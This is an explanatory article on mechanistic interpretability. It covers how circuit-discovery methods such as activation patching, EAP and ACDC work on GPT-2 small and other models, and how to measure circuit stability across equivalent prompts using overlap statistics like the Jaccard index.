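# Measuring whether discovered circuits are stable across equivalent inputs

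## What is a discovered circuit, and why might it change from run to run?

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Much of the work on language models involves looking for circuits, which are small sets of the network's components that researchers think produce a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. Algorithms now do much of the searching. They take a model and a batch of prompts and return a set of components.

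As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues observe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), papers tend to present that set of components as a single object, such as "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit". This assumes that running the same algorithm on new prompts of the same kind would return the same components. The algorithms don't guarantee this, because a discovered circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts.

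### The model as a graph

The usual example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It appeals to researchers largely because it is much smaller than current models, so they can test its parts one by one. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The model has 12 layers between input and output. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The resulting 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks all take their input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it.

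Because the stream is a sum, the input to any head or block is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each earlier node has three separate edges into an attention head, because the head uses its input as a query and a key, which together determine which positions it attends to, and as a value, which determines what it copies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small: 28,512 between two heads, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP block or the model's input, 78 among the blocks and the input, and 157 into the final output.

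Let p be the number of candidate components, the units a circuit may include. If the candidates are heads and blocks, p is 156; if they are edges, p is 32,491. But p depends on how the model is represented as a graph as well as on the model itself. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the same network 2,041 edges, which is the total when all the heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead puts a separate copy of every node at each position in the text, which yields roughly 590,000 edges on prompts about a sentence long.

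### Patching a single prompt

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how strongly the model prefers the correct name, "Mary", by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, and the model favoured the correct name in 99.3% of them.

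To find out which components are responsible, researchers need a second prompt that lacks the crucial information but is otherwise as similar as possible to the first. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Neither of the first two names then occurs twice, so the model has no good reason to prefer one over the other. Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt.

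Activation patching then takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every component's output (its activation).
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the corrupted run, and let everything downstream recompute.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the first pass and 2.4 on the third. (These two figures are invented.) Then the component was carrying something that the model needed, and its effect on this prompt is 1.2. If the difference barely moves, the component did not matter here, or something else made up for its loss. To test an edge, one overwrites only the copy of the activation that goes to one particular receiver. This is path patching, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the effect in essentially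 this form:

$$s_e(x, x') = L(x) - L(x \text{ with edge } e \text{ set to its value on } x')$$

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and L the chosen measure, such as the logit difference. One can also patch in the other direction, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising and the reverse noising, and warns that the two test different things.

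### How algorithms score and prune edges

Patching every edge separately is slow. Even in a small model with 32,491 edges, it takes about 32 million passes for 1,000 prompts. Three algorithms that avoid some or all of these passes appear often in work on stability.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the experiment with a bit of calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compute the gradient of L, which is the rate at which L changes as the signal along an edge changes, and multiply it by the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. For an edge from u to v, with u's output written z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one:

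$$\text{change in } L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for all the edges at once. The algorithm averages the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs, sorts the edges and keeps the top k. This is less accurate than patching each edge separately. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed et al. found that the scores only weakly matched the true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

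A straight-line approximation fails worst where the gradient is flat at the clean prompt, because an edge there scores zero even if actually swapping its activation would change the answer. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues use EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points, five in their experiments, on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. The fix matters in practice, since on one grammar task EAP's selections of 100 and 200 edges contained no connected route through the model, and removing the dangling nodes left nothing. This removal step also means that a circuit can have fewer edges than requested. On that task, requesting 1,000 edges left 807 with EAP and 916 with EAP-IG.

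*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which actually patches edges and has no k to set. The algorithm starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and checks how much further the pruned model's predictions drift from the full model's. It measures this drift by KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged over the prompts. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In one of the paper's runs, 68 of about 32,000 edges remained. The size of the circuit is therefore a result of the search, and it can differ between runs.

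Attribution methods are still competitive with newer ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MIB* to compare ways of locating circuits, and attribution methods shared the top places with methods that train an on/off mask over the graph.

Most of the stability evidence comes from three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI)** is the Mary-and-John task.
- **Greater-than**, from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, asks for an end year later than the start year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the corrupted prompt changes the start year's last two digits to 01.
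- **Subject-verb agreement (SVA)** asks for a verb that fits "The keys on the cabinet", and the corrupted prompt has "key" instead.

### Discovery as estimation

The greater-than prompts come from a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots. Hanna and colleagues had 120 nouns for one slot and 768 usable start years for another, so the template can produce 92,160 different prompts. To keep the computation manageable, they searched for the circuit with 490 of them, about half a per cent, but their claim is about how GPT-2 small handles all the prompts the template can produce.

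Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, take this seriously and describe circuit discovery the way a statistician would. Each edge has a score on each prompt pair, and that score varies from pair to pair even when researchers compute it by exact patching. The quantity of interest is the edge's mean score over the whole distribution of prompts, $\mu_e$. What the researcher has is an average over n sampled pairs:

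$$\bar{s}_e = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i, x'_i)$$

A selection rule, such as "keep the top k", then uses these averages to decide which edges to include in the circuit. The model's weights stay fixed, and the procedure should return the same circuit if the prompts and settings are the same. Changing the prompts shifts every average slightly. This doesn't affect the selection of most edges, but it can change whether an edge near the cutoff is included.

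An invented example shows how changing one prompt can change the circuit. A method keeps the k = 2 edges with the highest average scores out of four candidates, using a sample of four prompts. Edge B scores 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40, averaging 0.45. Edge C scores 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.42, averaging 0.43. A second researcher draws the same prompts except for the third, and on the replacement B scores 0.40 and C scores 0.52. B's average falls to 0.40 and C's rises to 0.46, so C now ranks above B.

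| Edge | Average, run 1 | Kept? | Average, run 2 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| B | 0.45 | yes | 0.40 | no |
| C | 0.43 | no | 0.46 | yes |
| D | 0.06 | no | 0.07 | no |

No average has moved by more than 0.05, and yet half the circuit is different. A fixed threshold would not have helped. With a cut at 0.42, run 1 keeps A, B and C while run 2 keeps A and C, so now the circuits differ in size as well. (How much the choice of cut-off matters in general is a separate question.)

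More prompts help separate B from C. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of σ from prompt to prompt, the gap between their averages over n prompts has a standard deviation of σ/√n. In run 1, σ is about 0.17. If the true difference between the two edges is 0.02, it takes roughly (2 × 0.17 / 0.02)², or about 300 prompts, for that difference to equal two standard deviations of the average gap. Half that difference would take four times as many prompts. A graph with 32,491 edges may well have many near-ties around the cut, and no number of prompts can resolve an exact tie.

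ACDC fits this picture, except that its decisions depend on each other. Wang and his co-authors imagine a model with two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. When ACDC tries removing the first pathway, the predictions hardly change because the second still works, so ACDC removes the first. The second is then indispensable and stays. If the algorithm had visited them in the other order, it would have kept the other pathway. Real pathways are rarely exact duplicates, so the effect of removing the first on the predictions may be just above τ in one sample and just below it in the next, and then one whole chain of edges replaces another. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the visiting order affected their results.

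### The runs as a table of zeros and ones

Call one complete application of a discovery method to one set of prompts a run, and let M be the number of runs. The results fit in a table with a row for each run and a column for each of the p candidates, with a 1 where the run selected the component and a 0 where it did not. Here are the two runs above and two more invented ones:

| | A | B | C | D |
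|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion frequency | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Adding up a row gives k, the size of that run's circuit. Counting the columns where two rows both have a 1 gives r, the number of components the two circuits share. For runs 1 and 2, r is 1. Averaging a column gives the component's inclusion frequency, the share of runs that selected it. Frequencies near 0 or 1 mean the runs agree. In a real study of GPT-2 small's edges, the table would have 32,491 columns, nearly all full of zeros.

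Statisticians have long studied this kind of table in work on feature selection, which means picking, from a large number of measured variables, the few that best predict an outcome, such as a handful of genes out of thousands that separate sick patients from healthy ones. Researchers noticed that a slightly different group of patients could produce a very different list of genes, and they developed many indices to measure the difference. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, start from the same kind of table, with M rows, and point out that any method that scores or ranks features becomes a subset selector once someone keeps only the top k. This applies to EAP too. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), which deals with microbiome data, uses the same M × p notation.

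The analogy between circuits and gene lists is close but imperfect. A gene can be on the list regardless of which other genes are, but dead-end edges are removed from a circuit, so whether one edge stays can depend on whether its neighbours do.

### Same parts, same behaviour, same as the model

The table records only which components each run selected. Structural stability is the degree to which the rows agree. The literature does not always distinguish it from two other properties.

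Faithfulness compares one circuit with the full model. The researcher disables everything outside the circuit, typically by feeding it corrupted activations, and checks how much of the behaviour is left. Hanna and colleagues put this on a common scale. With b for the full model's performance on clean prompts, b′ for its performance on corrupted ones and c for the circuit's performance, faithfulness is

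$$\frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model with its information taken away. Other recipes are in use. Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads with their average activations and reported that their 26-head IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. There is also some disagreement about what the number is for. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers want the components that help performance, while others want every component with a real effect, including those that push against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads of the second sort for IOI. A circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, which is good news on the first reading and a defect on the second.

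High faithfulness does not determine which components a circuit contains. In the example with two parallel pathways, each pathway alone is perfectly faithful, so two runs can return equally faithful circuits with no components in common. The real IOI circuit is a milder case. Wang and his co-authors also assembled a simpler version without the heads that oppose the answer or the backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones, and its faithfulness was comparable.

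Functional stability measures how similarly the circuits from repeated runs behave when each one runs in isolation. Two circuits with a faithfulness of exactly 1 on every prompt behave like the model, and therefore like each other. Below that, two circuits can have the same faithfulness score and still behave differently, because the score is an average over prompts. For example, suppose two circuits each give the model's answer on 90 prompts out of 100. They may be interchangeable if they fail on the same ten prompts, but if their failures don't overlap, they disagree with each other on 20 prompts despite their equal scores.

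## Which inputs count as equivalent, and how should the repeated runs be made?

To measure stability, researchers have to change something between runs, and what they change determines what the result means. If the circuit from the second run has little in common with the first, the likely explanation depends on whether the prompts were resampled or translated into French.

### From resampled prompts to translated ones

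This table lists seven changes, roughly ordered by how much they alter the text.

| Change | Example | What different circuits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | Draw 500 prompts, with replacement, from the same 500 | A few prompts decide which components make the cut |
| Fresh sample from one template | Fill the slots again from the same word lists | The sample is too small, or many components nearly tie |
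| New slot words | Use names that appeared in no earlier prompt | Some components handle particular words |
| Changed token statistics | Use only rare names | Some components depend on how common a word is, or frequency tips the choice between near-equal components |
| Paraphrased instruction | "Rate this sentence" for "How good is this sentence?" | Some components respond to the wording of the request |
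| New template | Passive for active, or three people for two | The model may solve the two forms differently |
| Translation | The same sentence in French | The mechanism may be specific to a language |

The first two changes don't affect anything the claimed mechanism could depend on, so if they alter the circuit, the estimate is noisy and the difference isn't evidence about the model. With new slot words and every later change, the model may really be doing something different. But sampling noise is still present, so low overlap between rare-name and common-name circuits is weak evidence of a different mechanism unless circuits from two samples of common names overlap more.

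Bayat Makou and colleagues built this comparison into their study of token frequency. In their copying task, the model has to continue a sequence like A B C D … A B C with D. They sorted the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of open language models, into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training text. For a fifth condition, they sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They then ran ACDC on three separate draws per condition, which gives 15 circuits, or 105 pairs, for each model. Of these pairs, 15 differ only by sampling, and the other 90 also differ in token frequency.

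It is harder to judge how much a rewording changes an input. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts given to models that rate texts. They first reworded only the instruction, then also renamed the field labels, for instance from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The first step changed the circuit about as much as resampling did, and the second changed it considerably more, although a human reader would barely notice the new labels.

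The same goes for templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. GPT-2's circuits fell into groups by the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller differences in wording. One can't tell from the text alone which changes will affect a given model's circuit.

Translation changes the words, the tokens, usually their order and sometimes the grammar. A change in grammar affects what result to expect, because a good model might need different circuits for different grammars. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, asked whether models share circuitry when two languages form words and sentences by the same process, and whether they use different circuitry when the processes differ. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal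 Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found evidence of sharing in four models, where mechanisms for three grammatical constructions transferred consistently between languages. However, Franco and colleagues found that IOI prompts in different languages reused components while the signals passing between those components were often specific to a language, a difference that a comparison of component lists would miss.

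### Changes of method

All seven changes keep the discovery method fixed. Méloux and colleagues distinguish variance due to prompt sampling from a circuit's robustness to methodological choices. These include the type of ablation (whether a corrupted or an average activation replaces the original), the estimator (EAP or EAP-IG, say) and the aggregation rule (mean or median over prompts). Changing one of these choices tests whether two procedures agree about the same data, and they can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if an edge has a large effect on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, its mean effect is nonzero but its median is zero.

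The corrupted prompt should count as part of the method, even though it is text, because it determines what information the experiment removes. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the "Sally" corruption leaves neither name as the right answer, whereas changing the second "John" to "Mary" would make "John" the right answer. The two corruptions may well identify different components. A paraphrase has to rewrite both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so researchers need to check that the two still differ in the same way.

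The discovery method also affects how much the choice of inputs matters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, modified EAP-IG to weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step. With this change, circuits from resampled prompts overlapped as much as before or more. Instability under resampling therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and testing one method isn't enough to establish how stable "the circuit" is in general.

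### What "equivalent" could mean

Most studies rely on human judgement and treat prompts as equivalent if people would call them the same task. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person can handle with one algorithm. For IOI, the algorithm is to find all the names, remove the repeated one and give the remaining one. This criterion is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the model, but the model may not group prompts the way people do. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared variants of a task that kept the same relation between input and output but differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs.

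Another criterion for equivalence is that the model gives the same answer to each input. Human judgement that inputs are equivalent doesn't guarantee this. Feldhus et al. give the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake.

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated their similarity at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked to classify them as similar or not. If the circuits for the two questions differ, the discovery method is not necessarily at fault.

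How strongly the model prefers its answer also matters. Wu and colleagues found that when the preference is weak, the importance scores are spread over more edges. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of the total importance, and near-ties at the cut-off are probably more common. Researchers should therefore compare the logit differences in both sets of prompts as well as the answers.

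Even equally confident answers can come from different computations, just as one person knows 7 × 8 by heart and another works it out. Ideally, the model would process equivalent inputs in the same way, but a researcher who selects inputs on this basis assumes what the comparison of circuits is meant to find out. There is also no agreed test for whether a model processes two inputs in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study when two models share an interpretation, and they note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

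Wu and colleagues nevertheless propose defining a task as "the collection of samples that engage the same circuit". They argue that human task categories may be artificial and may not match divisions within the model, and that their definition is operational and could help people steer a model by intervening on its circuits. They concede that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

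If inputs count as the same task only when they yield the same circuit, stability is true by definition. A passive version of an IOI prompt that yields a different circuit would belong to a different task, so no experiment could show that the original circuit is unstable. Taken literally, the definition would also split a single template into many tasks, since resampling alone can change the circuit. It therefore needs a tolerance for differences between circuits, and to set one, researchers must already know how much overlap to expect from circuits that are really the same.

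Rai and colleagues propose a testable way to group prompts by the model's internal computation. They describe each prompt by its edge scores, cluster the prompts, find a circuit for each cluster, and test which held-out prompts each circuit is faithful to. They use random groupings of the same data as a control. The method did best on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. The clusters' circuits split clearly along the variants in four of these pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than chance. For now, it seems safer to choose inputs by the human criterion, check that the model's answers match, and leave open whether the internal computation matches too.

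### Reference families and triangulation

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the human criterion more exact. Let π be a function, called a predicate, that extracts from a prompt whatever the behaviour ought to depend on. A reference family for the prompt x is a set of variants with the same predicate value:

$$R(x) = \{r_1, \dots, r_K\}, \qquad \pi(r_k) = \pi(x) \text{ for every } k$$

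Everything else that varies, such as language, script or style, is the environment. For example, if the behaviour is choosing a grammatical gender when translating into French, English, German and Spanish versions of a sentence can belong to one family. A version with "she" in place of "he" can't, because the person's gender is part of the predicate. If researchers forget to include gender in π, they may mistake a correct response to a change of meaning for an unstable mechanism.

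Long therefore recommends auditing the families of equivalent inputs. Simple rules can check that two versions mention the same names, and human annotators can compare meanings. A language model could also compare meanings, but if it is related to the model under study, both may make the same mistakes. Researchers can plant errors to see whether the test catches them.

Triangulation is a rule for accepting or rejecting a circuit that some other method has found. It samples many interventions and counts how often the result is as predicted:

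- **Necessity:** disabling the circuit lowers the task score by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency:** patching in the circuit's activations from a prompt with a different predicate value moves the score in the predicted direction, again by a set amount.
- **Invariance:** patching from a prompt with the same predicate value in another environment barely changes the score. Nor does patching components that only track surface features, such as which language the text is in.

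An earlier version, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, requires for invariance that the task score, given the circuit's internal states, follow the same distribution in every environment.

If T(e) is the probability of a correct prediction in environment e, Long accepts the circuit only when the overall score is high enough and

$$\min_e T(e) \ge \eta$$

so a good average can't hide a failure in one language. To set η, one runs the test on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and picks a threshold that few of them pass.

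This rule does not require structural stability. Long allows a different circuit for each environment and uses learned maps to convert activations between them, so two circuits with no components in common could pass. A flexible map might perform part of the computation itself, so Long fits the maps on separate data and limits how much they may distort the activations. Long gives a protocol and expected outcomes but no experimental results, so we don't know how many published circuits would pass.

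### Circuit stability as a property of the model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses "circuit stability" for something else: how consistently a model applies one way of reasoning across the parts of a task. Sun divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. For each subtask s, the soft circuit $c_s$ gives every edge a score, which is the average change in a performance measure when that edge is ablated. There is no cut-off and no k. Sun then compares two soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation, K, which is 1 if they rank all the edges in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if

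$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of ways to divide up the task. The condition holds if the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε even for the worst of these divisions. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

The main experiment tested gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on additions in which each number had one to eight digits, which makes 64 subtasks. At α = 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second, although a model that had fully learned that a + b = b + a should treat them alike. The model's accuracy also differed between a subtask and the one with the lengths swapped, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

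A second experiment shows that circuit stability is desirable only when the inputs are equivalent. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions with and without parentheses. When "not" is the only operator, parentheses don't change the answer, but the model's soft circuits differed significantly and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. With "and", parentheses can change the answer, since "not (True and False)" is true while "not True and False" is false. The circuits also differed on these expressions, but accuracy held up much better.

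Finally, Sun found that asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sport. Sun split the questions into five groups at random, and acknowledges that comparing such groups measures something like the sampling variance of the scores. This is therefore a fresh-sample test in the table above, not a comparison of different subtasks.

The link with generalization is so far a correlation in a few models and tasks. Sun's numbers are also hard to compare with the overlap of top-k circuits, because Spearman's correlation is computed over the ranking of all edges (more than 79,000 in Gemma-2-2b) and gives a swap between two negligible edges as much weight as an equally large swap at the top.

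### Designing the runs

If a template can generate as many prompts as needed, the simplest way to measure sampling noise is to draw a new set for every run. With a fixed dataset, researchers can split it or bootstrap it. Feldhus and colleagues split theirs into two disjoint halves, found a circuit on each, and repeated this with ten random splits. But each circuit uses only half the data, so it is noisier than the one the researchers would publish from the full dataset.

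A bootstrap resample is as large as the original sample but contains only about 63% of its distinct prompts, some of them several times. Its averages vary around the original sample's averages, not the true ones. Suppose two edges compete for the last place in the circuit and their average scores are roughly normally distributed. If they are truly tied, the same edge wins in two fresh samples half the time, but in two bootstrap resamples two-thirds of the time, because one edge already scores higher by chance in the original sample. If the true gap between their averages is twice the standard deviation of the gap measured in fresh samples, fresh samples agree about 96% of the time and bootstrap resamples about 89%. Bootstrapping can therefore make a circuit look either more or less stable than it is.

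Sample size has to be the same in every arm of the comparison. When Feldhus and colleagues cut one set of restaurant and business reviews from 500 prompt pairs to 145, the overlap between Gemma-3-12B's split-half circuits fell from 46.5% to 22.4%. If they had compared a large set of original prompts with a small set of paraphrases, they could easily have attributed such a drop to the wording.

A paraphrase experiment can also keep the same slot words in both wordings or draw new ones. If the slot words stay the same, only the wording can change the circuit. If they are new, sampling noise can change it too, so the fair benchmark is the overlap between circuits found on two samples in one wording. Feldhus and colleagues compared their paraphrase results with the overlap between circuits found on disjoint halves of the data. If their paraphrased prompts contained the same texts as the originals,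 that benchmark includes sampling noise that the paraphrase comparison lacks, and rewording may matter more than their figures suggest.

The value of k, the corruption and the scoring method should stay fixed too. ACDC has no k, so researchers who use it need to check whether the circuits differ in size. A size difference alone lowers the overlap, and Bayat Makou and colleagues got systematically larger circuits for rare tokens.

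Results from Méloux and colleagues show that arms are hard to compare when they differ in several ways. Averaged over models and tasks, their circuits had a Jaccard index (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.56 under bootstrap resampling and 0.80 under paraphrasing. This difference may not mean that resampling prompts disturbs a circuit more than rewording them, because the paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement, for which the study had no paraphrases. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the paraphrase circuits. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so something else probably differed between the arms.

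It is also easy to overstate how much data the runs provide. M runs give M(M−1)/2 pairs, so Wu and colleagues got six overlaps from four samples of 1,000 prompts. These six are not independent, because each run appears in three of them, and one odd sample can pull all three down. Let v be the variance of a single overlap and ρ the correlation between two overlaps that share a run. If the runs themselves are independent, the variance of the average overlap is

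$$\frac{v}{M(M-1)/2}\,\bigl[1 + 2(M-2)\rho\bigr]$$

Treating the pairs as independent leaves out the term in brackets. With ρ = 0.25, four runs provide as much information as three independent pairs instead of six, and 100 runs as much as 99 instead of 4,950. If all the runs are bootstrap resamples of one set of prompts, even these smaller counts are too optimistic about new data, since every run shares the peculiarities of that set.

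## What does the Jaccard index show, and what does it hide?

Most studies of circuit stability compare runs by the Jaccard index, the shared components divided by all components in either circuit. If circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ have $k_1$ and $k_2$ components and share r, then

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|} = \frac{r}{k_1 + k_2 - r}$$

The index is 0 when the circuits have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For M runs, the usual summary is the mean over all pairs:

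$$\bar{J} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} J(C_i, C_j)$$

In the earlier table of four runs, run 2 selected edges A and C, and the others selected A and B. Each of the three pairs that include run 2 shares one edge out of three, so its Jaccard index is 1/3. The other three pairs each have an index of 1, so the mean is 0.67.

### Reading a score

A Jaccard index of 0.5 does not mean that the circuits share half their components. When both have size k, the formula becomes J = r/(2k − r), and solving for the shared fraction gives

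$$\frac{r}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

| J | Share of each circuit found in the other | Edges in common if k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 33% | 67 |
| 0.33 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 133 |
| 0.56 | 72% | 144 |
| 0.80 | 89% | 178 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 189 |

J is lower than the shared fraction because swapping one component both shrinks the overlap by one and grows the union by one. Some papers report the shared fraction itself and call it the Dice index. *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models*, a paper on feature selection, lists Jaccard and Dice among several ways of scaling the same overlap. An overlap reported as 72% in one paper and 0.56 in another may therefore be the same result.

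The conversion from Jaccard index to shared fraction is exact for one pair but not for a mean. If half the pairs score 1 and the other half 0.12, the mean index is 0.56, but the average shared fraction is 61%. Méloux and colleagues got mean indices of 0.56 for bootstrap resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing, so the average shared fractions are at most 72% and 89%.

The index needs only the two lists of components, which can differ in length. It doesn't need p, which helps because the number of edges in GPT-2 small can be 2,041 or 32,491 depending on how one draws the graph. Adding candidates that no run selects leaves J unchanged. Because 1 − J is a metric, researchers can map many circuits and look for groups, as Méloux and colleagues did. Nearly everyone uses the index, including people who work on other kinds of network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, reports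 the mean pairwise index over 20 circuits per image class at each of five sample sizes.

### Overlap by chance

The drawback of leaving out p is that J doesn't separate real agreement from the overlap that any two random selections would have. Suppose two runs each pick k of the p candidates at random. Each component in the first circuit has a probability of k/p of being in the second, so the expected overlap is k²/p. Putting this in place of r gives

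$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/p}{2k - k^2/p} = \frac{k}{2p - k}$$

This is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't quite the ratio of the averages. The Pythia rows below use the average circuit sizes that Bayat Makou and colleagues got with ACDC.

| Candidates | p | k | Expected in common | Chance J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Edges, GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 500 | 7.7 | 0.008 |
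| Edges, Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2,277 | 64 | 0.014 |
| Edges, Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 409 | 126 | 0.18 |
| Heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 20 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 100 | 69 | 0.53 |

The Jaccard index (J) expected by chance depends on the fraction of candidates that each circuit keeps. When this fraction is small, the chance level is about half of it. A 200-edge circuit keeps 0.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. If two such circuits have a J of 0.6, they share 150 edges, while two random ones would share about one. For circuits that keep 100 of 144 heads, a J of 0.6 is barely better than chance. Two such circuits must share at least 56 heads, so their J can't fall below 0.39.

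*On the Stability and Homogeneous Ensemble of Feature Selection for Predictive Maintenance* points out that larger subsets generally overlap more even when the selection is no more stable. This also affects comparisons between models. Circuits from repeated draws in one frequency band had a mean J of 0.79 in Pythia-70m and 0.38 in Pythia-1.4b. The chance levels also differ, at 0.18 and 0.014, but by much too little to explain the whole gap. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, and Nogueira and colleagues offer indices that correct for chance.

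Sparse circuits can overlap far more than chance predicts and still be mostly different. Two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with 12 edges in common would score ten times the chance level, even though 188 of the edges in each would be missing from the other. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of defensible settings. The mean J was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for the median circuit size, but Mahale gives little weight to that margin.

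The Jaccard index also depends on whether researchers compare two circuits by their edges or by the heads and blocks those edges touch. According to Mahale, a random draw of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and blocks in GPT-2 small. Two such draws would have a J of about 0.016 on edges and 1 on heads and blocks. Real circuits can also be large enough to overlap heavily by chance. In Pythia-70m, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found involved 85% of the heads, and two random sets of heads that size would have a J of about 0.74.

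The gap between the edge and node indices is often smaller. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from learned features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network extracts from the model. Between circuits built from two samples of examples, the Jaccard index was 0.77 for edges and 0.86 for nodes on one task, and 0.58 and 0.62 on another. An edge can change while both nodes it connects stay in the circuit, so the node index will usually be higher. This makes a Jaccard index hard to interpret unless we know whether it compares edges or nodes.

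### Circuits of different sizes

If a 100-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 500-edge one, they share 100 edges out of 500 and J is 0.2. In general, J can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. A score of 0.2 could therefore mean that two equal-sized circuits share a third of their edges, or that one run simply stopped pruning earlier than the other. Containment tells these cases apart:

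$$\text{containment} = \frac{r}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

It is 1 in the nested case and 0.33 in the other.

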